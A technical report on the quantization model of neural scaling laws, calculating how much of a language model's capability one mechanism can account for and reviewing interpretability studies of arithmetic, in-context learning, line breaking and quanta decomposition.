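### Which observations could separate the theories?

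We can't distinguish between these explanations by measuring more loss curves, since all of them can produce a power law. The success of the joint Quanta law isn't decisive either, because Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) derived a joint law for parameters and data from a model with random features and no skills.

| Theory | What sets the exponent for network size | What a larger network does better |
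|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | How fast use frequencies fall | Problems that need rarer skills |
| Data manifold | Dimension of the data | All problems, through finer approximation |
| Strong superposition | Overlap between directions | Potentially all problems, through less interference |
| Percolation | Cluster sizes or dimension, depending on the data | Rarer clusters or finer approximation |

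The most direct test would be to change how often skills are needed, train new networks and see whether the exponent changes. Michaud and colleagues did this with the parity puzzles, and the exponents changed, though not exactly as predicted. In language, it would be easiest to start with facts, because researchers can write artificial biographies and decide how often each person appears. If the exponent changed with the frequencies, that would favour QH3 over explanations based on dimension or interference. In the theoretical result for text from an artificial grammar, however, rule frequencies did not affect the exponent for next-token prediction, which is evidence against QH3.

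Researchers could also look at which predictions improve in a larger network. In the quantization model, once a network has learned a common skill, extra size does not improve predictions that need only that skill. If interference limits the network, those predictions should keep getting slightly better as it grows. The smooth losses in Connect Four look more like gradual improvement, though positions are not skills. For language, the comparison would require tokens known to depend on a single common skill, which the gradient method does not identify reliably.

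Finally, researchers could make a network wider and shallower while keeping its number of parameters fixed. This would help separate the two explanations, because interference depends on width, but in the quantization model only the number of parameters matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape made little difference within a wide range, which is easier to explain if performance depends on capacity. Their result doesn't show that skills fill that capacity, since the manifold theory also relates performance to the number of parameters.

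## If the model is right, how large a share can one mechanism have?

The loss formula that Michaud and colleagues derived also implies how much of a capability any one mechanism can account for. They did not publish that calculation, so the shares below were calculated from their formula for this report. A mechanism's share is the fraction of the total improvement, in loss or in score, that is due to it. The calculations treat each mechanism as one quantum. A mechanism that carries out several would have the sum of their shares.

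It is easiest to start with the broadest capability of all, predicting text in general. The total improvement is then the difference in average loss between a network that has learned nothing and one that has learned every quantum. If each token uses one quantum and every quantum brings the same benefit, the size of that benefit cancels out, and a quantum's share equals its use frequency. The most useful quantum therefore has a share of

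1 / ζ(1+α)

where ζ, the Greek letter zeta, is shorthand for a plain sum:

ζ(1+α) = 1 + 1/2^(1+α) + 1/3^(1+α) + 1/4^(1+α) + …

The first term, 1, represents the most useful quantum, and each later term represents the next most useful one. At α = 1, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64, so the top quantum has a share of 1/1.64, or about 61 per cent. When α is smaller, the later terms shrink more slowly, so the sum is larger and the top quantum's share is smaller. As α approaches zero, the sum grows without limit and every share approaches zero.

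One quantum accounts for more than half of the total only if all the others add up to less than 1, which requires α to be above about 0.73. Most published estimates of α for language models lie between 0.07 and 0.6, so if the basic model is right, no single mechanism accounts for most of what these networks have to learn. How far the top share falls below half depends heavily on the estimate of α.

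| | α = 0.083 (Pythia) | α = 0.34 (Chinchilla) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top quantum | 8% | 28% |
| Share of the top ten | 22% | 63% |
| Quanta needed for half the total | about 2,400 | 4 |
| Quanta needed for 90% of the total | about 630 billion | about 500 |

With the Pythia exponent, abilities are spread over too many quanta for anyone to explain a network by studying a few mechanisms. Understanding four quanta would be enough to understand half of the improvement if the Chinchilla exponent applied instead.

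The figure of 630 billion quanta is about a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest Pythia model, so much of the "total" at α = 0.083 is improvement that none of these networks could ever make. Each learned quantum has a larger share if we count only the improvement a network has already made. In a network that has learned 1,000 quanta, the top quantum's share is then 17 per cent at α = 0.083. At α = 0.34, its share rises only from 28 to 31 per cent.

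### The irreducible loss

Much of the difference between the two exponents exists because the Chinchilla fit subtracts the irreducible loss and the Pythia fit does not.

Leaving the irreducible loss in the total makes the exponent look smaller. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats, a small network's reducible loss is 1 nat, and the true exponent is 1/3, so the reducible loss halves each time the network becomes eight times as large. The first eightfold increase lowers the total loss from 2.7 nats to 2.2, and a power law fitted to those totals has an exponent of about 0.10. The next increase lowers the total to 1.95, for an apparent exponent of 0.06. The apparent exponent shrinks because the reducible part, which keeps falling at the same rate, makes up less and less of the total.

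Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the losses of the six Pythia models behind the estimate of 0.083. Including an irreducible loss nearly doubled the exponent and reduced the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold. An extra adjustable parameter can never worsen the best fit to six points, but the change in the exponent is large. At α = 0.16, roughly double the original value, the top quantum has a share of 15 per cent, and about 43 quanta make up half the total, instead of 2,400.

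The same pattern appears when researchers measure scaling with computation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier studies and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all those that left out the irreducible loss. Chinchilla's exponent is about 0.15, but a plain power law fitted to the same data also gives about 0.05.

A fit that subtracts the irreducible loss suits the quantization model better, but nobody can observe that loss directly. *Skaling* (2026) explains that the data constrain it only weakly, and that the other fitted numbers shift to compensate for an error in its estimate. The paper instead compares pairs of training runs in which one run used at least as much of both resources as the other and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the irreducible part, so researchers can estimate the exponents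 first and the irreducible loss afterwards. On two data sets, this method reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's errors in predicting losses outside the fitted range.

For the Chinchilla models, the exponent for parameters seems fairly stable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the reconstructed data, and the irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats, but the exponent changed only from 0.34 to 0.35, with a standard error of 0.02. Varying the new exponent by two standard errors either way would put the top quantum's share between about 26 and 32 per cent.

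That range may be too narrow. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other versions of the Chinchilla formula that fitted at least as well as the one the usual procedure returned. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of the difference arose because the usual procedure had not found the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove it. In an artificial example, the estimates from two curves with fitting errors within 1 per cent of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

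The fitted exponent also depends on how researchers count parameters. The estimate of 0.083 leaves out embedding parameters, whereas Barkeshli and colleagues included them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every model's parameter count raises the exponent. The constant makes the small models look closer in size to the large ones, so the same fall in loss seems to require a smaller proportional increase in size. Counting embedding parameters has a similar effect, because they usually make up a larger fraction of a small network than of a large one. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), the treatment of embedding parameters, the use of smaller models and the choice of formula together roughly explain why Kaplan and colleagues and the Chinchilla study reached different results.

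Xu and colleagues obtained two values of α from the joint Quanta law, 0.14 and 0.50. The top quantum would have a share of 13 per cent with the first value and 38 per cent with the second.

### The first few quanta

Even if the exponent were measured perfectly, we would know little about the top quantum. The networks on a scaling curve have probably all learned the most useful quanta already, so differences in their losses come from quanta further down the sequence. The formula for the largest share assumes that the power law measured on those later quanta also holds for the first ones.

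If α is 0.34, the top quantum has a share of 28 per cent, but the same scaling curve is also compatible with a largest share of 11 or 63 per cent. Suppose the top quantum is split into a hundred quanta of 0.28 per cent each. A network that has learned tens of thousands of quanta will have learned all hundred, so its loss will be practically unchanged. The largest share is now 11 per cent, which belongs to the quantum that used to come second. If the top ten quanta are instead a single mechanism, its share is 63 per cent, again with practically no effect on the losses of large networks.

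The gradient method does not fill this gap, because its slope comes from ranks 100 to 1,000 and its sample left out many cases of copying, which may be one of the most useful skills. Measuring the start of the sequence would require studying very small networks or the earliest part of training. Induction heads are a likely candidate for an early place, because their formation left a visible bump in the loss.

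The calculation also depends on QH3, because we can infer shares from a loss exponent only if the frequencies of the quanta cause it. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on an artificial network of 8,192 points, joined at random by about 53,000 links. At each step, the walk moved to a randomly chosen neighbour. The frequencies of the points and links followed no power law, yet the loss fell roughly as a power of the transformer's size, with an average exponent of 1.03. Putting that value into the share formula would give the top quantum a share of 62 per cent. But if we count knowing the neighbours of one point as a quantum, the average share is about 0.01 per cent, and none is much larger.

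### What a larger network adds

The model gives a firmer answer about the gains from scaling. Suppose that a small network has learned 1,000 quanta and that a larger one has learned 337 times as many, which is the ratio between the parameter counts of the largest and smallest Pythia models. (The largest did not fit the trend, so this is an application of the formula rather than a description of that model.)

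The most useful quantum that the larger network adds is number 1,001. At α = 0.083, its share of the gain is

1,001^−1.083 / (1,001^−1.083 + 1,002^−1.083 + … + 337,000^−1.083)

which is about 0.02 per cent. Every other new quantum has a smaller share. Half of the gain comes from the first 12,000 or so new quanta, and the other half comes from the remaining 324,000.

This result hardly depends on the exponent. At α = 0.34, the largest share of the gain is about 0.04 per cent, although changing the exponent to this value raised the top quantum's share of the total from 8 to 28 per cent. The result also doesn't depend on whether the first few quanta follow the power law, since both networks have already learned them.

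The largest share of the gain that one quantum can have depends on how many quanta the smaller network starts with, and nobody knows that number. The share is tiny whether the network starts with 100 quanta (about 0.2 per cent) or 10,000 (about 0.002 per cent).

The smoothness of measured scaling curves gives some independent support. Suppose a single quantum accounted for a fifth of the gain across a series of seven models, and the rest was spread evenly over the six steps between them. The loss would fall by a third of the total gain in one step and by about 13 per cent of it in each of the others, a difference that would be easy to see.

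Under the quantization model, no single mechanism makes a larger model better than a smaller one at predicting text. One mechanism could still account for a large share of what both models can do.

### A share of what?

All these shares are for predicting text in general. A narrower capability, such as coding, uses only some of the quanta, and their shares of that capability depend on which ones it uses.

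Suppose that coding uses every fiftieth quantum, numbers 50, 100, 150 and so on. The kth coding quantum then has a frequency proportional to (50k)^−(1+α), which equals 50^−(1+α) × k^−(1+α). The factor 50^−(1+α) is the same for every coding quantum, so it cancels when we divide by the total, and the shares are the same as for all text. At α = 0.083, the top coding quantum accounts for 8 per cent of the improvement in coding, and the top 2,400 or so together account for half. The shares would also be the same if coding used every tenth or every thousandth quantum.

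The quanta in a real capability would not be so evenly spaced. If the top coding quantum were number 10 instead of number 50, and the others stayed where they were, its share would rise from 8 to 33 per cent. One unusually common skill can therefore account for a large share of a capability even when the rest of the list follows the power law.

Tests change the shares much more, because a test's writers decide how often each skill occurs in it. If a test has 500 equally weighted questions, each depending on a different one of the first 500 quanta, every quantum has a share of 0.2 per cent. In ordinary text, with α = 0.083, the most common of these quanta would occur about 840 times as often as the rarest and account for 18 per cent of the improvement from the 500. The two percentages are shares of different things, so neither is more correct.

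At the other extreme, a narrow task may need only one quantum. A network's score at continuing repeated sequences of random tokens might depend almost entirely on induction heads, whose share would then be close to 100 per cent. The same mechanism could have a share of a few per cent in predicting text and almost none in a test of rare facts.

A mechanism's share of "reasoning" depends on which problems count as reasoning and how much weight each one gets. Two researchers using different reasoning tests could find very different shares for the same mechanism in the same network without either being wrong.

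### Unequal benefits and overlapping uses

The calculations so far assume that every quantum brings the same benefit whenever a network uses it. If the benefits differ, a quantum's share is its use frequency multiplied by its benefit, divided by the sum of these products over all quanta.

A network might predict a token from its overall frequency alone until it learns a quantum that removes all the loss on that token. In that case, rare quanta bring larger benefits than common ones, and the top quantum's share falls from 8 to 1.3 per cent at α = 0.083, and from 28 to 8 per cent at α = 0.34.

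Unequal benefits can also increase one mechanism's share. If the top quantum brought ten times the benefit of any other quantum, its share at α = 0.083 would rise from 8 to 46 per cent. A scaling curve would not reveal this, because it contains little information about the first few quanta. To rule it out, researchers would have to measure how much the most common mechanisms improve the predictions that use them.

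When predictions are polygenic, a quantum's use frequency differs from its share of the improvement, even if all quanta are equally beneficial. Suppose each token uses ten quanta on average, and each quantum lowers the loss by the same number of bits, whatever else the network has learned. The use frequencies then add up to 10 instead of 1, while the shares still add up to 100 per cent. At α = 0.083, the top quantum would help on 79 per cent of tokens but account for only 8 per cent of the improvement. Someone who found this mechanism active on four out of five tokens could easily mistake it for the source of most of the improvement.

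### When many skills need the same one

Shares become ambiguous when skills depend on one another, because a quantum's benefit then depends on what else the network has learned. Suppose a test asks 1,000 equally weighted questions, such as who wrote a certain book. To answer one, a network has to parse the question (work out what it is asking) and know the relevant fact. The same parsing step serves all 1,000 questions, but each needs its own fact. For simplicity, assume that a network scores nothing on a question if it can't parse it or doesn't know the fact.

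A network with the parsing step and all the facts scores 100 per cent. Removing one fact lowers the score by 0.1 points, but removing the parsing step lowers it to zero, so by this measure the parsing step seems to account for the whole score.

But a network with only the parsing step also scores zero, because it has none of the facts needed to answer the questions. If we measure each mechanism by the score it achieves alone, parsing has a share of zero, and so does each fact.

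A mechanism's share also depends on the order of learning. If a network learns to parse first, each fact it learns afterward raises the score by 0.1 points, and the facts account for the whole gain. If it has already learned the facts from other text, learning to parse raises the score from zero to 100 in one step. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, many scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required form.

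One way to get a single number is to average the credit over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. For each question, parsing comes before the required fact in half of the orders and after it in the other half, and whichever comes later gets the credit.

| How we assign credit | Parsing step | Each fact | Sum over all 1,001 parts |
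|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost by removing it from the complete network | 100 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Points gained by adding it to an empty network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all orders of learning | 50 | 0.05 | 100 |

Only the last row adds up to 100 and so divides the whole score among the parts. In that row, a single mechanism gets half of the score, far more than it would if the 1,001 parts were independent and equally useful. Prerequisites can therefore concentrate a capability in a few mechanisms in a way that the basic quantization model does not allow. They also weaken the result about scaling, because one new quantum could greatly improve a larger network's score on a particular test if that quantum made many skills usable at once. However, an effect large enough to matter for text in general would cause a visible step in the average loss.

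Any number of mechanisms can each be necessary for most of a capability, but at most one can account for more than half of it. If every question required ten shared steps as well as its own fact, removing any one of the ten would lower the score to zero. Yet averaging over all orders of adding the mechanisms would give each step only one eleventh of the credit (about 9 per cent).

Researchers often study a mechanism by switching it off and measuring how much worse the network performs, which tests whether the mechanism is necessary. To find out how much of the performance it accounts for, they would also have to measure what it contributes when other parts are missing. Comparing networks that all have the mechanism would help too. In the example, two networks with the same parsing step could score 10 and 90 per cent, entirely because of differences in the facts they had learned.

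## What has been found inside particular capabilities?

To work out one mechanism's share of a capability, researchers first have to decide what counts as one mechanism. They can't treat each part of the network as one mechanism, because one attention head can do several jobs and one job can take dozens of heads. Researchers who use different methods therefore get different counts for the same network, and so different shares.

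### One mechanism or many?

Neurons are a poor unit of analysis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers often train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's internal activity. It learns a dictionary of features and reconstructs the activity at each token by adding up only a few of them. On a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the active features might include one for Paris and one for tall buildings.

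The researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. A single feature for dogs, for example, might become separate features for puppies, guide dogs and dog breeds. If every feature counted as a mechanism, using a larger dictionary would increase the number of mechanisms even though the network had not changed.

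In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger dictionaries contained features for rarer chemical elements, and an element that appeared more often in the training data was more likely to have its own feature. This resembles the quanta sequence, but it reflects which features dictionaries of different sizes contain, not the order in which the model learned about the elements. Even the largest dictionary had no feature for some of the London boroughs that the model could name, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding quantum.

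A dictionary can also split something continuous into separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A dictionary might use seven features for this circle, but we could also treat it as a single object on which each day has a position. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold.

Features describe what is active inside a network, whereas a quantum is supposed to be a piece of computation. Parameter decomposition comes closer to this because it divides up the parameters themselves. Braun and colleagues (2025) wrote a network's parameters as a sum of components, chosen so that each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a version that is easier to apply to larger networks. Both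 groups tested their methods mainly on small artificial networks. The two aims can conflict. A component that adds any two digits is more complex than one that only adds 3 and 4, but a network needs fewer components of the first kind. The number of components found therefore still depends partly on how researchers weigh having simpler components against having fewer of them.

### How much does a circuit reproduce?

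Once researchers have proposed a circuit, they can test how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces by itself. They keep the parts that belong to the circuit and replace the output of every other part with its average over many prompts. The circuit's faithfulness is then

(score of the circuit − baseline) / (score of the whole network − baseline)

where the baseline is the score when every part gives its average output. If the whole network scores 100, the circuit 92 and the baseline is 20, the faithfulness is 72/80, or 0.90.

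High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. The whole network has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so the figure means little unless we also know the circuit's size. Faithfulness also differs from a share, because two circuits that could each do the task alone would both have a faithfulness near 1, but their shares could not both be near 100 per cent.

The choice of prompts for the averages matters too. If researchers average over arithmetic prompts only, the replaced parts can still indicate that the next token should be a number. The circuit then doesn't have to supply that information, so its faithfulness measures only how well it picks the right number.

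### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism behind simple arithmetic in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations, and kept only problems the model could solve.

In Llama3-8B, the model described in most detail, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the feed-forward layers then produce the answer. The circuit needed only six attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication. Its faithfulness ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Because the circuit included the feed-forward layers, it showed only roughly where the computation happens.

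The researchers therefore looked at individual neurons in the second half of the network. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was most active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a particular remainder or a pattern of digits. Each neuron raised the score of the right answer slightly, and together they made it the highest.

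An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the problems on which the neuron was strongest.

To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems covered by that rule, and by less on other problems. They then switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

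Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm, which fits the idea that a capability consists of many small mechanisms. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated over training, but the snapshots, taken 10,000 steps apart, were too far apart to show whether each heuristic appeared suddenly.

The researchers' account doesn't fully explain the models' mistakes. If a model failed because it lacked the right rules, fewer rule-following neurons should apply to the problems it got wrong. On average, more of them applied to those problems, but their total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. The researchers also defined the types of rule themselves, so any pattern they didn't think of would not appear in the results.

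### Arithmetic as trigonometry

A few months later, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed a single method for addition. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also used the first two models.

The researchers found that the models represent a number in several ways at once. One part of the activity grows steadily with the number, along a line. Other parts trace circles, repeating every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Combining a line with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so they called the representation a generalised helix.

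To add two numbers, such as 58 and 67, a network can add their angles on each circle, as one adds hours on a clock.

1. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 58 is at 0.8 of a turn and 67 at 0.7. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, so the last digit is 5.
2. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, 0.58 and 0.67 of a turn make 1.25 turns. This ends at 0.25, so the last two digits are 25.
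3. The line gives the approximate size of the sum, which distinguishes 125 from 25.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by transplanting activity from one problem to another. Inserting the real activity for the first number raised the score of the corresponding answer, and inserting only the part described by the helix raised it by up to 86 per cent as much. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions achieved up to 73 per cent. But for multiplying a number by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard summary (66 per cent against 85), so the models seem to also use other information about numbers.

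In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. With only 1 per cent of its neurons working normally and the rest fixed at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80 per cent of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the important neurons with values calculated from the helices, the model kept about 75 per cent of that performance. If that ratio applies to the whole 1 per cent, the helices account for about 60 per cent of the problems.

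The central step, in which layers 14 to 18 calculate the helix for the sum, is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation, but they suspect that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and they acknowledged that a model might combine this method with others.

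### One algorithm, two paths or thousands of rules

Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths. One estimated the approximate size of the answer, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model's explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the 1. Their tracing method follows one prompt at a time, and they wrote in 2025 that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

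These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that reads the circle repeating every two numbers could respond to even numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues would list as a rule about remainders. A neuron that reads the circle repeating every 10 numbers would seem to follow a rule about the last digit, and one that reads the line, a rule about size. The bag of rules could be the trigonometric method seen one neuron at a time, and the two paths in Claude could be the line and the circles.

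Nobody has shown that the descriptions match in this way, and they still differ on how the parts work together. In the trigonometric account, the network first builds a representation of the sum, and later neurons read the answer from it. In the other account, many neurons support the answer independently. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by damaging the representation of the sum and checking whether nearly all the rules stop working at once.

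The studies also covered different problems. GPT-J solved 81 per cent of additions with numbers up to 99 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, which included instructions in the prompt. It solved only 23 per cent in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. A model might use a precise method for small sums and looser rules for larger ones.

Addition can be described as having one mechanism, two, or thousands. If they all contributed equally, each one's share would be 100 per cent, 50 per cent or about 0.03 per cent.

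### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is the strongest candidate for a broad capability with one dominant mechanism. Olsson and colleagues argued that this mechanism is the induction head, but they found its contribution hard to measure. They measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In their small models, removing most of the other attention heads seemed to improve it. When damage makes ordinary prediction worse, earlier text can reduce the loss by more, so the difference can grow. They concluded that in-context learning is not the simple sum of each head's contribution.

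Other researchers use the term for a different ability, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", the model should continue with "slow". Some attention heads produce activity that represents the task, here giving a word's opposite. If researchers record this activity, called a function vector, and add it to the model's own activity while it reads a prompt without examples, the model tends to give opposites there too.

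Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they gave each model prompts with the example answers shuffled. They replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

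The top 2 per cent of heads on this measure hardly overlapped with the top 2 per cent of induction heads. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had between 5 and 15 per cent. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could also disrupt function vectors. The researchers therefore kept the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa.

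The models were tested on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

The order was reversed on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. Which mechanism matters more for in-context learning therefore depends on which of the two measures is used to define it.

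The importance of a mechanism can also depend on the network's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples. But in the models with added or repeated layers, induction heads eventually became more important for predicting tokens late in a long text.

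### Function vectors are not one mechanism either

In a model with 1,024 attention heads, the top 2 per cent is about 20 heads, and they don't all do the same thing. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that, on two kinds of task in three Pythia models, some of the heads researchers would select as function-vector heads work against the correct answer. Selecting heads by how strongly they respond to the examples in a prompt can therefore pick out heads with opposite effects.

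Some tasks also use other heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is off by one, such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5". To continue the pattern, a model has to add the numbers and then add 1. The heads that add the extra 1 did not overlap with the function-vector heads from earlier work, and each contributed a different part of the operation.

Even if all the function-vector heads worked as one unit, they would account for only part of the performance. They represent which task the examples demonstrate, but to continue "fast →" with "slow", the model must also have learned that the two words are opposites. Like the shared parsing step in the example of the 1,000 questions, these heads can be necessary for many tasks but not sufficient.

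Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head as seven Pythia models trained. Induction heads appeared suddenly, after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 steps and gradually grew stronger until training ended. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no induction head had first behaved like a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

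If they are right, removing induction heads from a trained model underestimates the heads' contribution to its abilities, because it can't show what the model would have failed to learn without them. The gradual growth is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of QH1, although it could be the combined effect of about 20 heads each changing suddenly at a different time.

### How a language model knows when to end a line

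Gradient clustering had already identified line breaking in fixed-width text as a skill of the smallest Pythia model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied the same skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, so it has to learn how many characters each token contains.

The computation has three steps.

1. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to get the number of characters in the current line. It infers the maximum width from the lines before.
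2. Attention heads compare these two numbers to estimate how much room is left.
3. The model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

In one prompt, lines could have at most 50 characters, and the current line had reached 42. The next word was "aluminum", which takes nine characters with the space before it, so the model had to start a new line.

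The researchers first looked for the character count with a dictionary of 10 million features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's. Ten of the features tracked the count. One was active when the line had between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. When the researchers plotted the model's average activity for every count from 1 to 150, the points formed a single twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation.

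The ten features mark places along this curve, so both descriptions are accurate, but the curve makes the second step easier to understand. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for the maximum width, and the match is strongest when the end of the line is a certain distance away. In terms of features, the same step is a large number of separate interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

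They also removed the six dimensions that represent the count, and the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activity for 42 characters with the activity for a different count, the model changed whether it predicted a line break. So the curve affects the model's behaviour, but only in one narrow skill, as we would expect of a quantum that few predictions use.

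Line breaking as a whole is less self-contained. Many attention heads build the curve together because no single head can produce all of it. The third step depends on predicting the next word, which the model has to do everywhere. The count is also imprecise. The researchers' estimates of it from activity in an early layer were typically off by about five characters. Another model's count could be more or less precise, so "learned" or "not learned" would not fully describe this skill.

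T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* describes similar features in downloadable models. Automatic labels for these features often missed their role in counting. Researchers who rely on such labels to sort features into mechanisms could therefore overlook the counting mechanism, even though its features are in their dictionary.

### Rebuilding a network from quanta

The studies above start from a skill and look for its mechanism. Minniti and colleagues instead tried to divide an entire network into quanta. They trained a very small transformer, with 29,196 parameters, to write numbers in English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. The training data was 300 numbers of up to six digits.

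They looked for quanta in the history of the network's training.

1. For each word to be predicted and each interval of training, they estimated how much the changes to each layer reduced the loss on that word.
2. They searched for groups of predictions that improved at the same times. A prediction either belonged to a group or did not.
3. They added groups until the next one would have explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in its layer.

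This gave 13 groups, which they treated as candidate quanta. They then trained a second network to imitate the first. In the second network, each candidate had its own unit, which could be switched on or off. This network had about a third as many parameters as the first.

| | Original network | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| Words predicted correctly, given the correct words before | 93.1% | 86.3% |
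| Whole numbers written correctly | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The two networks produced the same word in 84.7 per cent of cases. The difference is larger for whole numbers because one wrong word makes the whole number wrong. On average, 4.7 of the 13 units were active for each word, so even this simple task was mostly polygenic.

Each prediction either belonged to a group or didn't, and the groups explained 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in the three layers. Without this restriction, the same number of components explained 75 to 79 per cent. One reason for the difference is that some updates made predictions worse, while a candidate quantum could only make them better.

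The number 13 also depends on the 3 per cent threshold. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the method found 22 groups. The researchers wrote a program for the same task and divided it into 20 parts, which they used as quanta in a separate experiment. Those parts reflect the programmer's choices, so they need not match the quanta in a trained network. But the three counts show that the number of quanta is not obvious even for a task with a short, known solution.

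None of the rebuilt network's units clearly handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the original network made its largest errors on such numbers. We would expect this if the original had not learned the relevant quantum. However, Minniti and colleagues caution that the original might spread its handling of zeros over many parts. They also note that the connections between the rebuilt network's units may not be those of a circuit in the original.

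### Narrow parts and shared parts

These studies found some parts that serve one narrow skill and others that serve many. Removing the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku mainly affected line breaks, whereas function-vector heads matter for learning many kinds of tasks from examples.

Arithmetic uses both shared and more specialised components. In Llama3-8B, the same three attention heads served all four operations. One copied the first number to the end of the prompt, another copied the operator, and the third copied the second number. The neurons that produced the answers were more specialised. On average, 54 per cent of the neurons that were important for either of two operations were important for both.

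In these examples, the broadest parts do general work, such as moving information or identifying the task, while more specialised parts supply much of the answer's content. If reasoning follows the same pattern, researchers might find a mechanism that nearly all reasoning problems need and still be unable to explain why a model solves one problem and fails at another.

| Capability | Range of the test | What the researchers identified | Result |
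|---|---|---|---|
| Naming numbers (tiny transformer) | Numbers with up to six digits | 13 candidate quanta | Rebuilt network chose the same word in 84.7% of cases |
| Addition (GPT-J) | Numbers from 0 to 99 | 1% of neurons | These neurons were enough for 80% of problems |
| Four operations (Llama3-8B) | Numbers up to 300 | A few attention heads and the feed-forward layers | Faithfulness of 0.90 to 0.98 |
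| Line breaking (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Lines of up to 150 characters | A curve in six dimensions | Changing the position on the curve changed the line break |
| Learning from examples (12 models) | 19 tasks | Function-vector heads | Removing them lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads |

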